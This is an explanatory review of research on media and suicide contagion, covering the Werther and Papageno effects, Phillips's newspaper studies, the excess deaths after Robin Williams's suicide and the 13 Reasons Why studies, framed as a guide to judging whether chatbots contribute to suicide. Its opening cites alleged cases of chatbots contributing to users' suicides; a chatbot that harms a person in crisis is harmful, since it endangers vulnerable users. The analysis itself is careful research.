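# What research on media and suicide contagion offers for judging whether chatbots contribute to suicide and self-harm

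## The question and the basic ideas needed to answer it

Suicide contagion is the idea that one person's suicide, or a story about one, can make suicide more likely among those who hear of it. Researchers have tested this idea for about fifty years by studying newspaper reports, celebrity deaths and television drama. A related question now is whether chatbots contribute to suicide and self-harm. A chatbot, or conversational AI, is a system that answers a user in natural language. Some are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, and others are companion apps, which act as a friend or partner. Many people tell chatbots about suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, from passing wishes to active planning) or self-harm (deliberate self-injury or self-poisoning, with or without intent to die).

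OpenAI (2025), in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Some users have died after such conversations. NPR, in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), reported the death of a 29-year-old woman who had confided in the chatbot but not in her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cite several cases in which families or survivors allege that a chatbot contributed to a suicide. Other users say a chatbot kept them alive.

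Neither kind of story shows what would have happened if the person had never used the chatbot. Someone who died after months of conversation might have died anyway, or might have turned to a friend instead, and someone who credits a chatbot with getting them through a bad night might have got through it without one. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes the case reports and untested legal claims as "neither population-representative nor causal". That is right, but they are still useful because a chat log can show exactly how a system failed a person in danger, which death rates cannot.

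### Three questions about cause

Public argument about chatbots and suicide tends to run three questions together:

- Did a chatbot contribute to one particular person's death?
- Do chatbots raise the risk for some users?
- Do chatbots raise or lower the total number of deaths and injuries?

Contributing here means making a difference to the outcome. A contributing cause need not be the only cause, or even the main one.

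The answers can differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's users would die by suicide over a year if the chatbot did not exist. Because of the chatbot, ten users die who would otherwise have lived, all of them under 20, and twelve live who would otherwise have died.

| Users | Deaths without the chatbot | People harmed | People protected | Deaths with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
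| Under 20 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 28 |
| 20 and over | 80 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 12 | 98 |

On balance this chatbot saves two lives, but it has also contributed to ten deaths and made its younger users much less safe. The better choice would be to keep the service for adults and change it for the young, since closing it would lead to two more deaths overall. Nobody would think of this option without asking about the risk to particular users. An executive who looked only at the total would see no reason to change anything for teenagers, and a campaigner who looked only at the ten deaths would want to close the service.

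The example also shows the limits of a death count. A researcher who somehow knew to expect 20 deaths among the young without the chatbot would find 28, an excess of eight, because the two young people the chatbot protected offset two of the ten it harmed. The count would not identify which of the 28 were those ten.

In 1897 the sociologist Émile Durkheim accepted that some people are open to suggestion but doubted that imitation happens often enough to change a society's suicide rate, as Domaradzki (2021) recounts in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*. Most later research on media tests whether he was right. It therefore mainly studies whole populations, sometimes groups such as teenage girls, and hardly ever individual deaths.

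### The Werther and Papageno effects

The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after a real or fictional suicide receives publicity. The sociologist David Phillips named it in 1974 after Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero dies by suicide and whose publication reportedly led to a spike in suicides among young men across Europe. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, give three mechanisms that might explain this rise. People may identify with the person who died. Repeated coverage may make suicide seem a more normal or acceptable response to difficulty. Coverage may also carry information about methods, which come to mind more easily for someone already at risk. Domaradzki distinguishes identification with people who resemble oneself in age, sex or circumstances from identification with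 people one admires, such as celebrities. Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Is the narrative the message?*, add that imitation can occur without either kind of identification.

These mechanisms predict somewhat different things, so the evidence can help distinguish them. If resemblance matters, suicides should rise most steeply among people similar to the person who died. If information about methods were the only mechanism, the choice of method might shift while the total number of suicides stayed the same. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues take the rise in total suicides after celebrity deaths as a sign that something besides this information also contributes.

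The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal ideation or suicides after stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, named it after Papageno in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*. He becomes suicidal when he fears he has lost his beloved Papagena, and three boys show him other ways of coping. The proposed mechanism is that audiences learn from the example of someone who copes. Hawley and colleagues point out that people can identify with someone who copes as readily as with someone who does not, so the same mechanism could raise or lower suicide risk, depending on what the person in the story does.

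Most published studies report harm. Of the 98 original studies in Domaradzki's review, 69 found a harmful effect of media stories, 16 found no effect, four found a protective effect and nine had mixed results. This count treats weak and strong studies equally and doesn't measure the size of any effect. A finding of "no effect" also doesn't mean that nobody was affected, because a story may harm some people and help roughly as many others.

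### Comparing with what did not happen

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the exposure. In *13 Reasons Why Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits for Self-Harm*, a study of a Netflix drama about the aftermath of a teenage girl's suicide, Felton (2023) writes the effect in a given month as Y(1) − Y(0). Y(1) is the number of emergency visits if Netflix released the series that month, and Y(0) is the number if it did not. Only one of these numbers can be observed. Similarly, when one person has used a chatbot, nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't, so it has to be judged. For groups, a researcher can estimate the counterfactual from other people who had no exposure or from the same group's past.

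When the stand-in is a group of other people, the usual measure is the relative risk, which is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed. A relative risk of 1 means no difference. In the invented example, the risk for users under 20 was 28/20, or 1.4 times what it would have been without the chatbot, and for older users it was 70/80, or about 0.88 times. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues pooled 14 studies and found a rate ratio, a similar measure, of 1.13 for suicides in the weeks after media reports of a celebrity's suicide, meaning 13% more deaths than expected.

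A relative risk above 1 does not necessarily mean that the exposure raised the risk. Confounding can produce a misleading association when something else affects both the exposure and the outcome. With chatbots, the obvious candidate is distress. Consider a hypothetical case in which confiding in a chatbot has no effect on self-harm. Each year, 10% of people in severe distress harm themselves, compared with 1% of everyone else. Severe distress affects half of the people who confide in chatbots but only a tenth of those who do not. The yearly risk of self-harm is then 5.5% among people who confide in chatbots and 1.9% among the rest, which gives a relative risk of 2.9 even though the chatbot causes no harm.

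Researchers can adjust for distress if they have measured it well, but often they have not. Confounding can also make a harmful product look safe, for instance if its users have more money or closer families than other people.

### Interrupted time series

A different approach avoids comparing users with non-users. An interrupted time series forecasts an outcome for a whole group from that group's own past and compares the forecast with what happened after some event:

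effect = observed outcome − forecast outcome

The method suits an event that reaches a whole population at a known moment, such as the release of a television series. It needs no unexposed group, which helps when everybody could have been exposed.

An invented example uses monthly emergency visits for self-harm among teenagers in a region where a new drama comes out on 1 April of the second year.

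| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, observed | 100 | 98 | 110 | 118 |
| Second year, observed | 110 | 108 | 120 | 143 |
| Second year, forecast | | | | 128 |

Visits in the second year had been running ten higher than in the first, so the forecast for April is 118 + 10 = 128. The estimated effect is 143 − 128 = 15 extra visits. Comparing April with March would have given 23, because that ignores the usual spring rise, and comparing it with the previous April would have given 25, because that ignores the upward trend. Whether 15 is a lot depends on how far off such forecasts usually are. If they are often wrong by 20, the April figure is not unusual.

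The estimate assumes that the forecast model is right. Felton grants that this will almost always be false in practice, so it matters how wrong the model is and in which direction. A model that misses a rising trend forecasts too low and makes the event look more harmful than it was. The estimate also assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. If a well-loved celebrity had died by suicide in the month of the drama's release, no model could separate the effects of the two events. A change in record-keeping can cause a similar problem, since hospitals that adopt a new coding system may report more or fewer cases without any change in their patients.

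A placebo test checks for this kind of problem by repeating the analysis on a group, an outcome or a date where the researcher expects no effect. Felton repeated the forecast for men and women aged 40 to 65, who were less likely than teenage girls to watch the series or identify with its main character. In the toy region, the researcher could repeat the analysis for visits by older adults. If their visits in April were also 12% above forecast, as the teenagers' were, the drama would be a poor explanation. If their visits matched the forecast, that would be reassuring, but it would not rule out another change that affected only teenagers, such as a new exam timetable.

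### Why suicide is hard to study

Suicide is statistically rare. About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023, according to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026). That is roughly 15 in every 100,000 people, and in a group of that size, chance alone could easily make the yearly number 11 or 19. A 13% increase in risk would add two deaths. A study would need close to seven million people in each of two groups to have the customary 80% chance of detecting that increase.

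For this reason researchers use national death records or study something more common, such as suicidal thoughts. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues cite a survey in which 9.4 million American adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year, nearly two hundred times the number who die. Suicidal thoughts are much easier to study, but they do not reliably predict deaths, because the great majority of people who have them do not die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that even among people whom clinicians place at high risk, only three or four in a hundred will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

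Suicide also has many causes. In Saltz and Leibowicz's summary, the strongest predictors are earlier attempts and earlier self-harm. The summary also lists depression, substance use, isolation, trauma and recent upheavals such as legal trouble. Several of these usually affect the same person. Judging whether a chatbot contributed to a death means working out what would have happened if the conversations had not taken place and everything else had stayed the same. This is harder when more of the other factors are present.

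Suicide and self-harm also vary with the calendar. In many countries suicides peak in spring, and teenagers' self-harm tends to follow the school year. The length of a month also affects monthly counts. Felton's data contain an estimated 8,099 emergency visits for self-harm by American girls aged 10 to 19 in February 2017 and 9,450 in March, a rise of 17%. March's three extra days alone would produce about two-thirds of that rise.

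Finally, death records come late. A coroner or medical examiner may need months to rule that a death was a suicide, and national figures take longer still. This delay is a bigger problem for studying chatbots than for studying novels or television series, because a developer may have replaced a chatbot's model several times before deaths during the chatbot's first months appear in the figures.

Anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States or Canada. People elsewhere can find a local service by searching the web for "crisis line" and the name of their country. If someone is in immediate danger, the number to call is the local emergency number.

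## Newspaper reports and celebrity suicides

For most of a century, few researchers tested Durkheim's claim that imitation is too rare to change a country's suicide rate. One who did, in 1967, expected suicides to fall in seven American cities while their newspapers were on strike, but found no fall. Phillips (1974), in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide*, instead counted suicides across the United States after newspapers reported a suicide on the front page.

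### Phillips's comparison

Phillips found 35 front-page suicide stories in the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967. Most were about people the public had barely heard of before they died. For each story, he compared the national number of suicides that month with the average for the same month in the year before and the year after. In November 1965, for example, two suicides made the front page and 1,710 Americans died by suicide. The figures for November 1964 and 1966 were 1,639 and 1,665, which average 1,652, so Phillips counted 58 extra deaths.

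He assumed that any effect would last about two weeks, so if a story appeared after the 23rd of a month, he looked at the following month. Because some stories shared a month, the 35 stories gave 33 comparisons. Suicides were above the expected number in 26 of them and below it in seven. If the stories had made no difference, chance would produce a result that lopsided about seven times in 10,000. Moving the cut-off from the 23rd to the 15th did not make the effect disappear. The average rise was small, at about 39 deaths a month or 2.6%, but the rise in the month after Marilyn Monroe's death in August 1962 was 12%.

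Phillips then checked whether more coverage went with more deaths. He used the *New York Daily News*, which had more than twice the circulation of the *Times*. When a story did not appear on the *Daily News* front page, suicides rose by an average of 25. They rose by 29 when it appeared there for one day, 35 for two days, 83 for three and 198 for four. A real effect would produce this order, but the two largest increases are based on stories about only three people. Two of the stories ran for three days, and only Monroe's ran for four.

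He also compared places where the suicides received different coverage. Four of them made the front pages in New York but not in the *Chicago Tribune*, and each time suicides rose by a larger percentage in New York City than in the rest of the country. With only four cases, this result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The comparison with Britain was stronger. After 16 sets of stories that the London *Daily Mirror* kept off its front page, suicides in England and Wales were on average 2.7% below the expected number, although they had usually risen in the United States. After the two stories that the *Mirror* put on its front page, suicides in England and Wales were 13.5% above the expected number.

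Phillips also considered whether a prominent story might have increased recorded suicides by making coroners more likely to classify doubtful deaths as suicides, rather than by affecting people at risk. If so, deaths recorded as accidents or homicides should have fallen as suicides rose, but he found no sign of this.

### The early objections

Averaging the years on either side controls for the seasons and any steady trend, but not for a recession that comes and goes in between. In *Imitation and Suicide* (1984), Wasserman extended Phillips's list of stories to 1977 and found the same rise, but he suspected that prominent people might be more likely to die by suicide in a downturn, when suicides in general are also higher. After he controlled for the season, the average length of unemployment and war, front-page stories as a whole had no significant link with the national suicide rate, but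 stories about celebrities were still linked to a significant rise in the month after the death.

Steven Stack's 2005 review of 55 studies later found a similar pattern. Only 36% of the findings showed a Werther effect, but the odds of finding one were about five times higher when a study covered an entertainer or a political celebrity. Fame may matter partly because it brings more coverage. In *The Impact of Hyper Media Coverage on Suicide*, Gundlach and Stack studied a period in 1913 and 1914 when New York's newspapers covered the suicides of ordinary people very heavily. They estimated that this coverage led to 89 additional deaths in the city. The effect appeared only above a certain amount of coverage and then levelled off.

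Baron and Reiss made a more damaging criticism in 1985. They re-examined two later studies by Phillips and his co-workers, one on television news about suicide and one on televised prizefights and homicide, and argued that the apparent imitation was a statistical artefact. The number of deaths varies with the calendar, by day as well as by month, so if the events under study also cluster on particular days, a before-and-after comparison can find an effect where there is none. Phillips and Bollen replied in the same issue of the journal with *Same Time, Last Year* (1985), accusing the critics in the subtitle of "selective data dredging for negative findings". Twenty years later, the psychologist James Hittner reanalysed data from two of the classic studies, using only the part of the suicide count that the expected count did not predict, and found partial support for the Werther effect.

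The argument over television news had a clearer outcome. In *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986), Phillips and Carstensen counted 1,666 teenage suicides in the week or so after such stories, when 1,555 were expected. They allowed for weekdays, holidays and yearly trends, and the rise was larger when more networks carried a story. Adult suicides hardly changed. But general features about suicide were followed by as large a rise as reports of a particular death, which fits imitation poorly because a general feature offers nobody to imitate.

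Kessler, Downey and Milavsky (1988), in *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicides*, then extended the end of the study period from 1979 to 1984. Teenage suicides rose after newscasts about suicide up to 1980 but fell after them from 1981, and there was no significant association over the whole period. Kessler, Downey and Stipp (1989), in *Network television news stories about suicide and short-term changes*, used a fuller list of broadcasts and found the same reversal among teenagers. They found no reliable association among adults in any part of the 12 years. They also noted that more comprehensive studies tended to produce smaller estimates. There is no obvious reason why television news would have endangered teenagers in 1980 and protected them in 1981, so the early association was probably at least partly due to chance or confounding.

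Local news gave mixed results too. *Are News Reports of Suicide Contagious?* (2006) studied six American cities over four months in 1993. Local television reports were associated with more suicides among people under 25 but, unexpectedly, fewer among people aged 25 to 44. By then, the claim that any prominent suicide story raises the suicide rate looked doubtful, but the narrower claim about celebrity suicides still had support.

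### After Robin Williams's death

The actor and comedian Robin Williams died by suicide on 11 August 2014. In *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018) used an interrupted time series to study suicides in the months after his death. Their model predicts each month's suicides from recent months and from the same months in earlier years. They fitted it to American death records from January 1999 to July 2014 and forecast the rest of 2014.

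From August to December, 18,690 people died by suicide, 1,841 more than the forecast of 16,849. The excess was 417 in August and 586 in September, then shrank each month to 204 in December. If all of August's excess came after Williams's death, that is about 20 extra deaths a day, the same rate as in September.

Fink and colleagues report a 9.85% rise, which is the excess divided by the number of suicides that occurred. Dividing the excess by the forecast number instead gives a rise of 10.9%, or a relative risk (RR) of about 1.11. Epidemiologists call the 9.85% figure the attributable fraction, which equals (RR − 1)/RR. It is the share of cases among the exposed that would not have occurred without the exposure, but only if the relative risk is causal. If the forecast was right and the publicity caused the whole excess, about one in ten of the Americans who died by suicide in those months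 would otherwise have survived those months.

The table shows each group's rise above its forecast. Fink and colleagues forecast the groups separately, so the group figures do not add up exactly to the total.

| Group | Forecast | Observed | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16,849 | 18,690 | 10.9% |
| Male | 13,065 | 14,463 | 10.7% |
| Female | 3,841 | 4,227 | 10.0% |
| Aged 12–19 | 841 | 1,016 | 20.8% |
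| Aged 20–29 | 2,600 | 2,864 | 10.2% |
| Aged 30–44 | 3,898 | 4,475 | 14.8% |
| Aged 45–59 | 5,219 | 5,582 | 7.0% |
| Aged 60 and over | 4,347 | 4,723 | 8.6% |
| Same method as Williams | 4,194 | 5,547 | 32.3% |
| All other methods | 12,743 | 13,143 | 3.1% |

Men accounted for about three-quarters of the extra deaths, and more of the deaths were among people aged 30 to 44 than in any other age group. Deaths by the method that news outlets had reported for Williams rose about ten times as steeply as deaths by all other methods combined.

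As a placebo test, Fink and colleagues ran the same forecast for August to December 2013, when there was no such event, and it closely matched the number of deaths. That test can't rule out a change in the underlying trend in 2014, and the 2015 figures give some reason to suspect one. Suicides ran along the upper edge of the forecast's margin of error all that year instead of dropping back to the forecast. The publicity may have had a very long effect, or suicides may have begun to climb faster for other reasons. In the second case, the forecast was too low and some of the 1,841 deaths had nothing to do with Williams.

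Phillips's method of averaging the years on either side would have put the expected number of suicides for August 2014 at 3,746 instead of 3,586, because August 2015 was so high. That would have cut the month's excess from 417 to 257. Fink and colleagues treat this as a fault in the older method, and they are right if Williams's death was still raising the number of suicides a year later. If the trend had steepened for other reasons, the older method gives the more accurate estimate.

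The length of the period is also questionable. Most earlier studies assumed that an effect lasts about four weeks. Fink and colleagues chose five months partly because the monthly numbers had stayed high until December, and choosing a period that way tends to make the total excess look large. The evidence for the first two months is stronger. Suicides in the United States were 14% above the forecast in August and September, and other researchers found two-month rises of 25% in Canada and 16% in Australia, which a cause specific to the United States would not explain.

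### The 2020 meta-analysis

Researchers may choose to study a particular famous death because it is striking, so the best guide to what usually happens is the 2020 *BMJ* meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues. They searched for studies up to September 2019 that compared suicides before and after news reports of real suicides, with a follow-up of no more than two months. They excluded fiction, data from before the end of the Second World War, studies of only one part of a population, and studies of newly emerging methods, which can spread over a longer period. Where several studies covered the same celebrities in the same place, they kept one, which removed 30 papers. The final analysis included 31 studies.

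They judged 20 of these to be at moderate risk of bias, 11 at serious risk and none at low risk. The main concern was confounding, for instance when a study had too few earlier observations to establish a trend or didn't account for seasonal changes. The main results come from the 20 studies at moderate risk, some of which contribute to more than one row here. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which indicate the uncertainty due to chance.

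| News reports | Outcome | Studies | Rate ratio | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08–1.18) | 28 days |
| A celebrity's suicide, with the method | Suicides by that method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18–1.44) | 28 days |
| Suicide in general, per extra article | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997–1.008) | 1 day |

The last row can't be compared directly with the first, and it doesn't show that ordinary reporting is harmless. It gives the effect of one more article, usually on the next day, while the first row gives the effect of everything that follows a celebrity's death over about a month. If the effect multiplied from article to article, ten extra articles would go with about 8% more suicides at the top of the last row's confidence interval. Four of the five studies come from Taiwan and Hong Kong. The studies also mix every kind of story, so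 harmful reports and helpful ones may cancel out.

The results of the celebrity studies differ far more than chance would explain. Their rate ratios range from 1.05 to 2.34, and about 84% of the variation between them is attributable to real differences between the studies (measured by I²). The average rate ratio was 1.17 in studies of entertainers and 1.08 in studies of other celebrities, some of whom were regional politicians most people would not have recognised. It was also 1.17 in studies of one celebrity and 1.08 in studies of several. The entertainer studies and the single-celebrity studies are largely the same ones, because researchers who write about one celebrity usually pick a famous entertainer, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of the type of celebrity from the effect of the number studied.

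The celebrity studies also showed signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Small studies with results between no effect and the average seemed to be missing, and if they exist, the true average is below 13%. The studies of deaths by the same method showed no such gap. Adding the studies at serious risk of bias lowered the celebrity average to 10%, and so did keeping only one of the three studies of Robin Williams. The study with the most celebrities, 109 of them in Japan, found a rise of 5%.

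These findings suggest that suicides rise by perhaps 5% to 10% after a typical celebrity's suicide, and by rather more after a star's. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues say their data cannot test causation directly, but they regard this as the clearest evidence so far that reports of celebrity suicides are associated with more suicides in the general population.

No later synthesis has replaced these figures, and *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* (2026) still uses them in discussing AI and suicide prevention. *New research on media coverage of mental illness and suicide* (Calvo Satorres, 2023) reviewed 15 articles on social media and reported a Werther effect in 11 of them. Publication bias could easily have inflated that count.

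### Four patterns that point to a cause

Researchers can't randomly assign countries to hear about a celebrity's suicide, so the argument that the publicity causes deaths relies on how the extra deaths are distributed. It draws mainly on four patterns, which are when the deaths occur, how they vary with the amount of publicity, how closely the people who died resembled the celebrity, and whether they used the same method.

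Phillips found no excess suicides in the month before a front-page suicide story. If the publicized suicide had been only the most visible death in a wave that had already begun, suicides should have been high before the story as well as after it. When a story appeared in the first half of a month, 98% of the extra deaths over that month and the next came in the month of the story, compared with only 47% when it appeared in the second half. This is what one would expect if the deaths followed the story.

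This kind of evidence depends on accurate dates. Phillips reported in a later study of deaths in 1977 that suicides in television soap operas led to real ones. Kessler and Stipp, in *Impact of fictional television suicide stories on U.S. fatalities* (1984), showed that he had relied on newspaper summaries and had the wrong date for eight of the 13 events. They found no effect when they did a more precise analysis.

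Precise timing also doesn't show what else happened at the same moment or how long the effect lasts. Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, built a model in which suicidal thoughts spread from person to person much like an infection. They fitted it to the period around Williams's death and to June 2018, when the designer Kate Spade and the chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain died three days apart. Both events produced a large but brief rise in the rate of spread. According to Powers Health's *Are Celebrity Suicides Contagious Among Regular Folk* (2024), deaths and calls to crisis lines returned to normal after about two weeks.

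The two-week figure is hard to reconcile with the five months of excess deaths that Fink and colleagues found. If it is right, much of the excess in late 2014 probably had other causes. However, the model assumes that suicidal thoughts spread and estimates how fast, so it is not an independent test of contagion.

Phillips found that the rise in suicides grew with the number of days a story spent on the front page, and was larger in New York when the story ran mainly there. A recession or a change in record-keeping would give no reason to expect either pattern, so these results are good evidence against an unrelated cause that happened to coincide with the stories.

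These studies are weaker evidence about what in the coverage causes harm. Editors give the most space to the most famous people, whose deaths may also cause the most grief and shock. Phillips tried to separate grief from imitation by looking at the deaths of eight American presidents. Suicides were above the expected number after five of the deaths and below it after three, which is no more than chance would produce. But most of these deaths were natural. The closest test of sudden shock was John F. Kennedy's assassination on 22 November 1963, and Phillips examined only that month, which had eight days left. National counts also cannot show whether the people who died by suicide had seen the coverage.

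Phillips predicted in 1974 that the rise in suicides after a publicized suicide would be steepest among people of the same sex and a similar age as the person who died, but he did not test this. Such a pattern would be evidence against causes that affect everyone alike.

Fink and colleagues think the deaths after Williams's suicide fit the prediction, because the extra deaths were most numerous among men and in what they call a similar age group to his. Their figures give little support to this. Most of the extra deaths were among men because men account for most suicides in any month, and the percentage rise was almost the same for women. Williams was 63, but the percentage rise was smallest among people over 45 and largest among teenagers. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues do cite evidence that deaths by the same method rose especially among men aged 45 to 64, so resemblance may have influenced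 some people.

Such a weak pattern does not rule out imitation, because people can identify with someone they admire who is nothing like them. But this makes the theory hard to refute, since a rise in almost any group would fit it. *Anomie or imitation?*, by Lutter, Roex and Tisch, proposes a sharper comparison. The effect should depend on the celebrity's status if people are imitating a role model, and on how unexpected the death was if it unsettles their sense of order, which sociologists following Durkheim call anomie.

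**Matching method** is the most telling of the four. Hoffman and Bearman (2015) accept that suicides rise after celebrity suicides but deny that imitation is the reason. They found that other exciting events, welcome or unwelcome, have similar effects on the daily suicide rate, and concluded that disruption causes the rise. Disruption could explain the timing and the dose. It does not explain why deaths by the celebrity's method rose by 32% while deaths by all other methods together rose by 3%, or why the same tendency appears across 11 studies of different celebrities. A recession or a general change in record-keeping would not produce this pattern either.

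Some of the matching deaths may have been people who were going to die anyway and switched to the method in the news, but switching cannot explain the increase in total deaths after Williams's death. If switching were the whole explanation, deaths by other methods should have fallen by about as many as deaths by the reported method rose. Instead, deaths by other methods rose slightly. Given that small rise, Hoffman and Bearman may also be partly right, with disruption adding some deaths and imitation adding more.

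### Deaths brought forward

Durkheim also thought that suggestion at most hastens suicides that would have happened soon anyway. The four patterns don't rule this out, because deaths brought forward by a few weeks would show the same timing, dose, resemblance and method as deaths that would not otherwise have happened. If he was right, suicides should fall below the expected number after the rise. For example, if publicity moved 50 deaths from October to September, October should have 50 fewer than expected.

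Phillips found no such dip in the following months. He concluded that the stories had done more than hasten deaths by a month or two, and that they might have hastened them by longer, or hastened some and caused others. The figures after Williams's death offer some support for this. If the 1,841 extra deaths would otherwise have occurred in 2015, that year's total should have fallen below the forecast, but it was above it. A faster underlying rise could have hidden a dip, so this evidence is suggestive at best. It may be impossible to tell from national counts whether deaths were brought forward by several years, because a dip of a few deaths a month would be lost in the normal variation. Even so, bringing a person's death forward by several years does them grave harm.

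## 13 Reasons Why and suicide deaths

Studies of celebrity suicides cannot show whether a fictional suicide has a similar effect. The evidence on fiction is more mixed, and a 2018 meta-analysis by Christopher Ferguson found no support for contagion from fictional suicides. The main test case has been *13 Reasons Why*, which Netflix released on 31 March 2017.

The series adapts a 2007 novel and has 13 episodes of about an hour each. Its main character, 17-year-old Hannah Baker, leaves audiotapes for the people she holds partly responsible for her suicide. The final episode originally showed her death in detail. The creators believed that showing how painful her death was would deter viewers. Suicide prevention organisations objected that viewers might imitate the scene and that the story made seeking help look futile. Netflix first put warnings on three episodes, added one about the whole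 series more than a month later, and cut the scene in July 2019.

### A release that resembled an experiment

The release of *13 Reasons Why* looked like a natural experiment, which is an event outside the researcher's control that changes exposure in a way that resembles an experiment. Netflix released all 13 episodes on the same day, so millions of people could watch the whole story within days of a known date, instead of over months as with a weekly series. The audience was also mainly young, so any deaths that the series contributed to should have been concentrated among teenagers, and older people could serve as a comparison.

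The resemblance was imperfect. Netflix began showing a trailer on 1 March, so some exposure came a month before the release. The company did not publish viewing figures, so researchers could not tell how many teenagers had watched or when. The release also came in spring, when adolescent suicides usually rise.

### The estimate of 195 extra deaths

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, used American death records from January 2013 to December 2017. They grouped people by age (10 to 17, 18 to 29 and 30 to 64) and analysed monthly suicide rates in two ways.

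The first analysis was a segmented regression, which fits one trend to the months before the release and another to the months after, and estimates the jump between them in April 2017. Bridge and colleagues added a repeating seasonal curve and used a quasi-Poisson model, which allows monthly counts to vary more than chance alone would predict. The second was Holt-Winters forecasting, which updates its estimates of the level, slope and seasonal pattern each month, then projects all three forward.

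This table gives the regression results. The last row is a placebo test, because a series about suicide should have no effect on homicides.

| Group | Deaths a month before release | Deaths a month after release | Jump in April 2017 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 10–17 | 116 | 150 | 29% (9% to 53%) |
| Boys aged 10–17 | 81 | 108 | 35% (12% to 64%) |
| Girls aged 10–17 | 36 | 42 | 15% (−11% to 50%) |
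| Aged 18–29 | 651 | 774 | 7% (−2% to 18%) |
| Aged 30–64 | 2,193 | 2,371 | 3% (−5% to 12%) |
| Homicides, aged 10–17 | 63 | 76 | 1% (−18% to 24%) |

The April rate for 10- to 17-year-olds was the highest of any month in the five years, with 190 deaths, according to infonews.ca's *Study: Kids' suicides spiked after Netflix's '13 Reasons'*. In the Holt-Winters analysis, the rate was above the forecast's 95% range in April, June and December, but also in March, before the show's release.

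From April to December, suicides among people aged 10 to 17 exceeded the forecast by a total of 195, with 58 of these in April and 137 in the next eight months. The total includes both boys and girls, although the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *No Clear Evidence of Increase in Adolescent Suicide After '13 Reasons Why'* (2020) describes all 195 as deaths of boys.

The homicide result makes it less likely that some upheaval raised violent deaths of every kind among the young. It can't rule out something that affected only suicide, such as an acceleration in adolescent suicides, which were already rising.

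Bridge and colleagues expected girls to be affected most, but they describe the association they found as restricted to boys. Their figures do not establish this, because the confidence interval for girls runs from an 11% fall to a 50% rise, which includes the 35% rise found for boys. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of this size between the sexes.

The estimate of 195 excess deaths is also much less certain than its published confidence interval, 168 to 222, implies. That interval is what one gets by treating the excess as a simple count of 195 deaths, but the excess is the difference between about 1,350 actual deaths and a forecast. Chance variation in the actual deaths would add or subtract about 72, and any error in the forecast would add to the uncertainty.

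The high figure for December is another reason for caution. Public interest in the series had faded long before then, so a continuing excess is more likely to reflect a forecast that was too low than an effect of the series.

### A second study, using social media to date exposure

In *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019) independently analyzed a longer run of the same records, from 1999 to 2017. They compared people aged 10 to 19 with those aged 20 to 29 and those aged 30 or older. They used the same general kind of forecasting model as was used for the months after Robin Williams's death.

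Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues had no viewing figures for *13 Reasons Why*, so they used social media to estimate when people had watched it. They collected about 1.4 million tweets about the series from April to June 2017, along with 26,000 Instagram posts by users with large followings. Of the users who posted about it in those three months, 84% on Twitter and 74% on Instagram first did so in April. The researchers therefore estimated the extra deaths for April alone and for April to June.

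| Group | Extra deaths, April to June (95% confidence interval) | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 10–19 | 94 (39 to 150) | 13.3% |
| Males aged 10–19 | 66 (16 to 116) | 12.4% |
| Females aged 10–19 | 37 (12 to 62) | 21.7% |

They modelled the sexes separately, so the last two rows don't add up exactly to the first. They found no significant rise in either older group. The larger percentage for females fits the expectation that a story about a girl would affect girls most, but the ranges for females (7% to 36%) and males (3% to 22%) overlap heavily.

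Because the monthly counts were skewed, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues repeated the analysis using the square roots of the counts. The three-month results remained significant, but the separate April results for males and females did not.

The death records do not show the match in method found in the celebrity studies, which was the strongest evidence for imitation after Williams's death. The rise was concentrated in a method that the series does not show for Hannah, and deaths by the method it does show were too few to analyse. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that imitation of the method shown might appear in non-fatal self-harm instead, which is possible.

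### Romer's reanalysis

Daniel Romer, research director of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that the series explained the rise in suicides among boys. He expected a story about a girl's suicide to affect girls more, and suicides among boys had already been rising for years before the series, a long-run pattern called a secular trend. He also thought the increase of about 20% in the suicide rate among males aged 15 to 19 from 2016 to 2017 was too large for one television series to explain.

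Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, took the same monthly rates for 10- to 17-year-olds and analysed boys and girls separately in three steps:

1. He fitted a trend to all 60 months and subtracted it. For girls the trend was a straight line. For boys it was a curve that grew steeper over time.
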